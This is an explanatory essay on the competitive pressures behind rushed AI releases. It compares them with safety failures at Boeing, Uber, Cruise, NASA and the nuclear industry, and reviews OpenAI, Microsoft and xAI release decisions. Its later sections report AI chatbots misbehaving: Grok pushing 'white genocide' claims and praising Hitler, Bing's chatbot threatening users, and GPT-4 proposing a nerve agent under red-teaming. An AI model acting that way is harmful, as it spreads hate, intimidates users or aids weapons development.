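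Today's AI companies are closest to the case in which competitors know each other's capabilities. In 2013 the paper could describe AI researchers as effectively ignorant of their own position, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Now companies publish test scores at every launch, and anyone can try a rival's released model. Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Public capabilities and short leads both point towards more risk-taking.

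The theory doesn't imply that companies should stop publishing what they know about safety, because the harmful information in it is about capability. It assumes that teams never learn how careful their rivals are being and can't promise to be careful if the others are. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that better coordination could let teams agree to move away from the equilibrium. Anthropic took a similar position in June, suggesting that a slowdown might help if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Some safety frameworks also tie a company's promises to its rivals' conduct. By November, though, Anthropic was delaying its next training run by at least six weeks without any such agreement. The theory allows for this if a company is far enough ahead to give up part of its lead.

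The theory's assumption of a single race fits the industry less well. Companies release new models every few months, and each win brings only a period of good sales, so a company that loses one round can win the next. It can also copy a rival's caution or punish its carelessness, which is impossible in a race that happens once. But even the company in fourth place could cause a disaster, whereas the theory assumes that only the winner can. And if AI that builds better AI ever gave one company a permanent lead, the industry would look much more like a single race.

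A company may come to see its rivals as enemies without any personal dislike, because it believes it would handle powerful AI more responsibly than they would. Their success then seems like a loss for the world. Every developer can believe this at the same time. Amodei admits a related tension in Anthropic's strategy. Leading the field helps the company pull others towards good practices, but it also makes the whole field go faster.

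### One mistake among several careful companies

Even if all the companies cared only about the common good, they would still release dangerous models too often, because when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with the spread of rabbits in Australia. The country had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin decided that a few would do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

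If $N$ companies each wrongly release a dangerous model with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If six companies each have a 5% error rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one errs is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%. To lower that chance to 5%, each company would have to reduce its error rate to about 0.85%.

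The error rate comes from noise in the companies' estimates. Each company estimates the value of a release, with errors as likely to be too high as too low, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is far below zero compared with the usual size of the errors, hardly any company gets it wrong. If it is only one standard deviation (a measure of the usual error) below zero, each company has a 16% chance of going ahead, and with four companies the chance that at least one does is about half. Companies could misjudge even a catastrophic model, because they usually have to estimate a small probability of an enormous harm, and sensible people can disagree about such a probability by a factor of a hundred.

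The 26% also depends on the errors being independent, and they probably aren't. AI companies use similar tests, read the same research and hire each other's staff. If all six always made the same judgement, the chance of at least one wrong release would fall to 5%. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If half of each company's 5% came from a blind spot that all six share, and the other half from its own separate mistakes, the chance would be about 17%.

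If six companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the expected number of wrong releases is 0.3 per round of decisions, whether or not their judgements are correlated. Correlation makes the wrong releases more likely to happen together. There is a 5% chance that all six companies release a dangerous model if their judgements are identical, but this would almost never happen if they were independent. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares the problem to banking before 2008, when regulators examined banks one at a time and missed the risks building up across all of them. For example, a trick that defeats the safeguards on one company's AI agent may also work on similar agents elsewhere before any company can respond through its own review.

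Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The companies could share their evidence before deciding, or they could vote. A company could also require a larger expected benefit before it acts, because if it alone wants to go ahead, it is probably the one that is mistaken. If a release needed votes from at least four of the six companies, and their errors were independent, they would approve a dangerous model less than once in 10,000 times. But if they all shared the same blind spot, the vote would be no better than asking one of them.

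The theory assumes that everyone is deciding about the same action and that it doesn't matter who takes it, so it fits some releases better than others. Publishing open weights comes close to meeting these assumptions. Once one company has published a model with a dangerous ability, nobody can take the weights back, and the other five achieve little by holding back. In an ordinary release, each company decides about its own model, with its own safeguards, and knows more about that model than its rivals do. The 26% is then the combined result of six separate risks, and a vote among competitors would be a poor way to reduce them.

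Requiring unanimous approval for a release can create the opposite problem, with the group blocking safe models too often. If any one of six reviewers can block a release, and each independently rejects a safe model 5% of the time, the group will block about 26% of safe models.

A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a broader objection, which the original paper partly supports. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice, since much progress came from people who ignored the majority. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A stronger reply for catastrophic risks is that even if most unilateral acts turn out well, a single release that kills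 millions could outweigh all the good ones.

### What liability, insurance, reputation and investors can change

Making companies pay for harm through the courts directly addresses Shavell's problem, but damages beyond the value of the company add no further deterrence. Shavell considers extending liability to others who have money and some control over the firm, such as a parent company. In the $10 trillion example, the company would wait if partners with more than $3 trillion of their own at risk could insist on it. Criminal penalties could also help, because executives fear prison regardless of what the company is worth.

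Insurance could cover harm beyond what a company could pay, but the company has little reason to buy enough of it. In the example, a fair premium for full cover without the delay would be $10 billion, and nine-tenths of that would go toward harm beyond what the company could pay. If the law required full cover, the company would delay the release, because spending $2 billion on the delay would cut the premium to $5 billion.

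Compulsory insurance encourages a company to be careful only if the insurer can tell how careful it is. If the insurer can't, the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and the insurance removes the company's financial reason to be careful. Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour. An AI insurer could confirm that a company has installed misuse filters, but it would struggle to judge whether staff had tested a model hard enough to find its dangerous abilities. The insurer would also need $10 trillion to cover a loss of that size, or it would be as unable to pay as the company it insured. Insurance therefore seems better suited to harms of a few billion dollars than to the largest catastrophes.

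Concern for reputation doesn't overcome the limit either, because owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If damages would already bankrupt it, losing its customers as well wouldn't add to their loss. Reputation gives a company more reason to avoid smaller failures, and failures that victims couldn't prove in court.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by a full unit. Amodei's "Race to the Top" in effect disputes this, since a company known for good practices attracts better recruits and more customers. If these advantages restored half of the lost speed, the effect would be the same as doubling $\mu$ in the equation for teams that know nothing about capabilities. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero for two teams, and from 80% to 60% for five. Customers' demand for the safety they can see could therefore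 matter a great deal, but it wouldn't end the race when there are many competitors.

Investors have some reason to prefer caution. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats AI failures as an ordinary business risk that can hurt shareholders through lawsuits and tighter regulation. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Those funds may have a further reason to want caution, because they own shares in nearly every listed company. A $10 trillion disaster would damage their other holdings too, so they would bear some of the harm that Shavell's firm ignores. But it is hard to see how they would use their influence, since shareholders rarely know about a risky release until it has happened.

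These pressures do little about the unilateralist's curse, because a company that releases a dangerous model by mistake sincerely believes the model is safe and doesn't expect to pay damages or lose customers. Fear of a lawsuit could still make it spend more on testing or require stronger evidence before a release, which would lower its error rate. Sharing evidence between companies addresses the cause more directly, because a company that hears why five others would refuse to release a similar model could discover its mistake in time.

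## Products shipped ahead of safety checks in other industries

Aircraft makers, car companies, NASA and nuclear plant operators ran internal safety checks long before AI companies did. When those checks failed, investigators could read the emails and question the people involved, so the public knows much more about the decisions behind those failures than about most AI model releases.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

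Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, the A320neo. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, until the pilots lost control and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 more people died.

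The main check on a new airliner in the United States is certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA delegates much of this work to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf. Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee describe how that worked in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and blame both Boeing and the FAA. Both organisations have suggested that the certification complied with the rules.

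Boeing had evidence of the danger six years before the first crash. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing staff repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew of it, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to. In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative again raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues discounted those concerns.

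The people who approved the design knew less than these employees did. In March 2016, two programme leaders approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speed. One of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told investigators that he hadn't known about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the 10-second test. Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of possible failures after the change. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing about the change.

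Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more planes, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

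The crashes cost Boeing far more than that. In January 2021 it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and shareholders sued its directors. Shavell's theory of firms that can't pay for the harm they cause explains little here, because Boeing could pay and so had a strong financial reason to fix MCAS. Its decision-makers either didn't know about the danger or thought pilots would cope.

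The FAA had the power to stop the plane, so this was also a failure of outside oversight. The agency depended on information from Boeing, and many of the employees responsible for providing it felt caught between Boeing and the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those employees who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the European Union and Canada.

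### Self-driving cars in Tempe and San Francisco

Uber had a much simpler safety check on its experimental self-driving cars, a person in the driver's seat. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times and never predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation that the system's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

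The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its computer was driving. According to KPBS (2019), Uber's system wasn't built to avoid an imminent collision either. That left only the operator, who could take over but was looking down towards where she had put her phone.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. Uber had cameras in its cars, but managers rarely used them to check on operators. The company had recently cut the crew in each car from two people to one, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager,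 emailed executives to warn that the cars were having accidents far too often, The Information reported in December 2018.

Uber's engineers seem to have been able to fix the software. The company later told investigators that a new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is Uber's own estimate, but it suggests that more testing off public roads could have found the fault. Nobody outside Uber had required such testing. Arizona had no process for approving test cars on safety grounds, and federal safety assessments were voluntary. The NTSB recommended making these assessments compulsory, in a passage that the road safety regulator NHTSA (2020) quoted in its reply.

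Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had more supervision. It needed state permits to carry passengers in San Francisco without a driver. In August 2023 California's utilities commission voted three to one to let it expand, over the objections of city officials. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet and adding to her severe injuries.

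Cruise's staff briefed regulators the next day. Some employees already knew about the dragging but hadn't told the colleagues who gave the briefings, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Those colleagues found out while showing the officials a video, but even then nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. They preferred to let the "video speak for itself", Fortune (2024) reported, although a poor connection stopped it from playing properly in some meetings. California suspended Cruise's licence on 24 October, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars the following month.

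Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. After interviewing 88 people and reviewing over 200,000 documents, the firm criticised the managers' attitude to regulators but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive in the briefings, according to Cruise. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that GM and Cruise were both clients of the firm, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine.

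The Cruise case bears on the argument that a developer can withdraw an AI model when something goes wrong, because someone has to report the problem honestly first. California had the power to take Cruise's cars off the road by suspending its licence, but it took three weeks to do so, partly because regulators had an incomplete account of one accident on a public street. A failure inside a company's own computer systems would be much easier to hide.

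### The Challenger launch

NASA had no outside regulator for the space shuttle, but it had an elaborate internal process. Before each launch, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers then reviewed the certificates and passed them up through two more levels to NASA headquarters. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* shows how NASA cleared the shuttle for launch through this process in January 1986 despite a well-documented danger.

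The danger came from O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA had classed them as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 it placed a formal constraint on further launches because of damage to the seals. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The officials at the top two levels of the review didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

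On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for 26°F (-3°C), and the coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). The engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber seals, so that they sealed the joint too slowly. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by standing by its recommendation.

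Morton Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against launching Challenger. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers reversed the company's recommendation not to launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

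Lund explained afterwards that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its rockets were ready, but that night the managers felt they had to show the opposite. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the commission. This change in the burden of proof was probably the main reason Thiokol approved the launch. Boisjoly's evidence was strong enough to justify waiting, but it couldn't prove that the seals would fail. He had photographs of soot from earlier flights, but he couldn't calculate the chance of failure, and one leak had occurred on a warm day.

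Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. That record offered limited reassurance, because even if each flight had carried an 11% chance of disaster, there would have been about a 6% chance that all 24 succeeded.

The top launch officials never heard about Thiokol's original advice, because Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds at Marshall's urging, to please a major customer. NASA's own safety staff had no part in the call, and the commission titled its chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program" (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

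### How people come to accept a danger

In a 1977 test, the booster joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had expected it to close. The following January, engineers at Marshall warned in a memo that the joint needed a proper seal to prevent "catastrophic failure". In a second memo a year later, they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

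Hot gas first damaged a shuttle booster seal in flight in November 1981. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to reach the seals, but the shuttle returned safely. As more damage appeared, they raised the amount they considered acceptable. Eventually the booster team stopped classing the damage as an anomaly. NASA's tracking system recorded only anomalies, so senior managers lost one of the ways they might have noticed the trend.

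The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers see damage that the design doesn't allow for, analyse it and find a reason to think the next flight will be safe. When that flight succeeds, they treat the damage as normal, so slightly worse damage seems only a small change. Each decision can follow the rules and seem reasonable to the people making it.

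The commission put more emphasis on managers who knew or should have known of a hazard and didn't tell their superiors. That interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident, according to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall. There is good evidence for both views. The unanswered memos and the waivers look like failures by particular managers. But even Boisjoly testified that test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions, so managers weren't the only ones who had grown used to damaged seals.

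How a company should prevent a similar accident depends on which explanation is right. If managers hid a known danger, the company could replace them or let engineers take concerns directly to top executives. If Vaughan is right, honest people in the same jobs would also have accepted the damage, so the company would need limits that it can't relax mid-programme, or reviewers who haven't spent years getting used to the problem. NASA's later history supports Vaughan. In 2003, after years of reforms, it lost the shuttle Columbia and seven more astronauts because staff had come to accept that pieces of insulating foam hit the shuttle during launches.

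Accepted deviation explains only part of the Boeing case. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed didn't work on more than 80% of its MAX planes. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and kept delivering planes without telling the airlines. MCAS was different because Boeing had no series of harmless MCAS failures to get used to. Boeing made a bad assumption about pilots and didn't revisit it.

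### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators who misunderstood the problem cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake 18 months earlier without serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. After the accident, the companies that ran American nuclear plants began checking one another.

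A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO collected reports of accidents and near misses from all of them and sent out the lessons, which had not happened after the Davis-Besse incident.

INPO also inspected each plant roughly every two years. Its staff and experienced people on loan from other plants spent about two weeks at the site, where they watched the control room, followed maintenance crews and questioned managers. Inspectors who had run reactors themselves were hard to fool. They reported to the company's chief executive. INPO later began grading the plants from 1 (best) to 5. The grades were confidential, but once a year INPO's president revealed them at a private meeting of the industry's chief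 executives. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considered embarrassment in front of other executives one of its main sources of influence.

Plants became more reliable. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later, and no American commercial reactor has melted down since. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) greatly tightened its own rules in the same years.

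The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the government regulator, the NRC. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote the company's board a damning account of its management, and the two top executives soon left.

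The companies also had a financial interest in one another's safety. Federal law requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers. The industry's mutual insurer based premiums partly on INPO's grades. A second serious accident might also have turned the public against nuclear power altogether, which would have hurt even the well-run companies.

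Even with all this, INPO and the NRC could both fail at once. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO's inspectors had missed it. The NRC had suspected cracks there and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but it let the owner run it until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that the NRC's wish to limit the owner's losses had influenced the delay. He also thought the NRC had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. Thiokol's managers had felt that NASA was demanding the same kind of proof from them on the night before the Challenger launch.

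A voluntary scheme without such support may achieve much less. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that companies in the scheme had reduced their pollution more slowly than companies outside it. At the time, the scheme had no outside inspections and no penalties for members that ignored the code.

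AI companies would also find INPO hard to copy because they compete with each other. American electric utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so one company lost nothing by helping another run its reactor well. An AI company that let its rivals' staff examine an unreleased model for two weeks could give away its most valuable secrets.

### How far the cases resemble AI releases

Everyone at Boeing agreed that a plane could crash, and Thiokol's engineers could examine damaged seals. AI developers often disagree about whether a model has a dangerous ability, and they have to judge from test scores and experiments. An executive who wants to launch can therefore find a defensible reason to doubt the danger. But hazards look clearer after an accident than before. The night before the Challenger launch, competent engineers disagreed about how cold would affect the seals, and Boisjoly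 lacked the data to settle the question.

Aviation also has far better developed tests. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers have decades of accident data to help them estimate the rate. AI developers have no comparable standard. The MAX crashes happened despite aviation's good methods because Boeing didn't apply them again after changing the design. A company with weaker methods can fail in more ways. But developers can run an AI model millions of times before release at little cost, whereas NASA had only 24 earlier shuttle flights to learn from.

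Governments and companies could also stop the harm in these industries once they recognised it. The FAA could ground every MAX in the United States, and Cruise could recall every car. Nobody could withdraw every copy of a model released as open weights.

A recall also comes too late for the victims of the first accident. With aircraft, the first crash may kill a few hundred people and prompt changes that save many more. Each of the two MAX crashes killed more than the 50 people in California's definition of AI catastrophe, but together they killed far fewer than the thousands in OpenAI's definition. The first serious failure of an AI model could kill thousands.

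### What a list of disasters leaves out

We can't use these cases to estimate how often internal checks fail, and they make failure look more common than it is, because investigators write long reports about products that killed people, but hardly anyone writes about a launch that a company quietly postponed. Suppose internal checks stop 45 of 50 dangerous products. Someone who studied only the five that got through would see a failure every time, even though the checks had caught 90%. The INPO example is biased in the opposite direction, because people cite it for its success.

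Lists of disasters also leave out safety failures that, by luck, didn't cause one. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed down the nose of the same plane on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and helped the crew cut power to the controls MCAS was using. Boeing's checks had failed just as badly before that flight, but without the crash the incident would probably have remained a little-noticed entry in a maintenance log.

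Warnings also look more decisive in hindsight. Suppose engineers had objected to all five dangerous products that were released and to 195 of the 950 safe ones. Only 2.5% of their warnings about released products would then have come before an accident. An executive who had seen most objections prove wrong might reasonably expect the next one to be wrong as well, but a 2.5% chance of an accident as bad as a MAX crash would still be a very good reason to delay.

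## AI models released before their safety checks were finished

Outsiders know about rushed AI releases mostly from leaks, court testimony and the companies' own explanations. In the known cases, a company skipped a review, allowed too little time for tests, released the model despite a warning, or published its safety report long after people had started using the model.

OpenAI appears most often, partly because more of its people have talked. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI over its change from a charity to a business. Several former OpenAI leaders testified in May 2026. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Because the case was about OpenAI's structure, the verdict doesn't settle whether the witnesses were right about its safety reviews.

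### Skipped reviews

Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, said the company did not tell its board before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in an interview that Fortune (2024) covered. Daily Journal reported that she repeated this in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis has children with Musk, which gives her a reason to take his side, but Toner has no such tie.

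Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's new board, replied to Toner in 2024 that a law firm's review had found that worries about product safety were not the reason for Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. That doesn't contradict her account of ChatGPT. A better defence is that the launch seemed minor at the time. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model months earlier and already sold developers access to similar ones, so a chat window added little obvious danger. There is also no sign that a rule required the directors to approve a launch. They lost a chance to ask questions, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have skipped a required test.

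GPT-4 was a much bigger step, and OpenAI tested it for longer. Fifty outside academics and experts spent six months trying to make it misbehave, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used it to suggest a new nerve agent. GPT-4 was also covered by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new models before release. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and used OpenAI's models in its own products.

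In late 2022, months before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested the model on users of its Bing search engine in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to the Indian news site Madhyamam's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test in India by accident, when an employee asked one of them, Tasha McCauley, as she left a meeting whether she knew about "the breach" there. Altman had just briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, according to a New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the matter "just was kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam adds that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. If so, whoever at OpenAI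 advised against the test may never have reported the problem to their superiors.

The Deployment Safety Board seems to have had no technical means of stopping Microsoft. The two companies had agreed to get the board's approval first, but Microsoft could run the model without it. Neither company appears to have faced any consequences for the breach.

Toner also accused Altman of giving the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. In one example from the same winter, Altman told the directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The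 error came to light when a director asked for the paperwork, Gizmodo reports.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described a similar episode under oath. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Murati had checked with the general counsel, who was "confused where sam got that impression", according to memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, quoted in Gizmodo. It isn't clear whether the model skipped the review.

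At the trial, Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Some of his critics tried to remove him, so their accounts may be biased. But Toner and Murati each describe checking a claim about a safety approval and finding it false. A review is easy to skip when the directors hear only from the chief executive whether it happened.

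xAI has had a review fail over a much smaller change. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. xAI said that someone had altered the bot's standing instructions without permission and had got around the company's review of such changes. It promised stricter checks and began publishing the instructions. Eight weeks later, after another update, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised, saying that the faulty code had been live for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying model. It has not explained why its new checks didn't catch the update.

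### Tests squeezed into less time

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) reported that the company's leaders had set the launch date and that testers had one week to look for catastrophic risks. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before anyone knew "if it was safe to launch", one person complained to the newspaper.

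A member of OpenAI's preparedness team acknowledged to the newspaper that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed for weeks so that it could start as soon as the model was ready, and it had scheduled human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

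The team had also agreed on a fallback with Murati in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. This was a sensible plan because executives have a strong reason to dismiss a test result when that is the only way to save the launch, and the fallback removed most of that reason. But it could help only if the testers found the problem within the week and the Safety Advisory Group had time to understand it.

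A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time further. Eight people, some on its staff and some outside testers, said OpenAI had given them "just days" for evaluations, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Some had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. One person testing o3 said OpenAI had been more thorough when the technology mattered less, and called the change "reckless". TechBriefly attributes the hurry to competition, especially from open-weight models such as those from China's DeepSeek.

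With GPT-4, testers had six months, and they found some of the worrying abilities only after two. A simple model gives a rough idea of what a shorter test might miss. If testers are equally likely to find a dangerous ability on any day, and need $T$ days on average, then the chance that they find it within $t$ days is

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

If $T$ is 60 days, testers have a 95% chance of finding the ability within six months but only an 11% chance within a week. The 60 days is a guess based on one model, and some abilities are obvious within hours. Still, the last weeks of a long test can matter a lot when the danger is hard to find.

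OpenAI replied that it now tests more efficiently. The Decoder reports that the company pointed to automated testing, and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. In the example above, automation that made the search ten times as fast would raise the chance that a one-week search succeeds from 11% to 69%. That is still well below the chance for a six-month search at the old speed. Automation helps less with laboratory studies, or when an expert needs time to think of a new attack.

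OpenAI also ran some of its safety tests on "checkpoints", versions of a model still in training, rather than on the finished models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the finished models. Testing a checkpoint is reasonable if the company allows a safety margin large enough to cover any ability the model gains afterwards, and the last stages of training can add a lot.

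In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In OpenAI's most demanding test, staff retrain a model to bring out its dangerous abilities. The Decoder found that the company's report on o3-mini, a smaller model, gave a result from this test only for the older GPT-4o. That result is weak evidence of whether o3-mini could give novices such help.

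Most of the OpenAI testers whom Sherwood News interviewed in 2024, however, thought the company took safety seriously and found the process robust. They had worked on earlier models, so their accounts and the 2025 complaints could both be right.

The most serious harm linked to GPT-4o was of a kind that its shortened safety tests weren't designed to find. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with the model, sued OpenAI that August and argued that it had rushed the tests to beat Google. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot repeatedly urged him to seek help. OpenAI's 2024 safety framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and models acting on their own, so another month of the same tests would probably have shown little about how the model treated a suicidal teenager.

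### Warnings that didn't stop a launch

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, and it soon began insulting and threatening users. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, wrote that it had tried to break up his marriage. Microsoft said very long conversations could confuse the model, and ten days after the launch it limited users to five questions per conversation.

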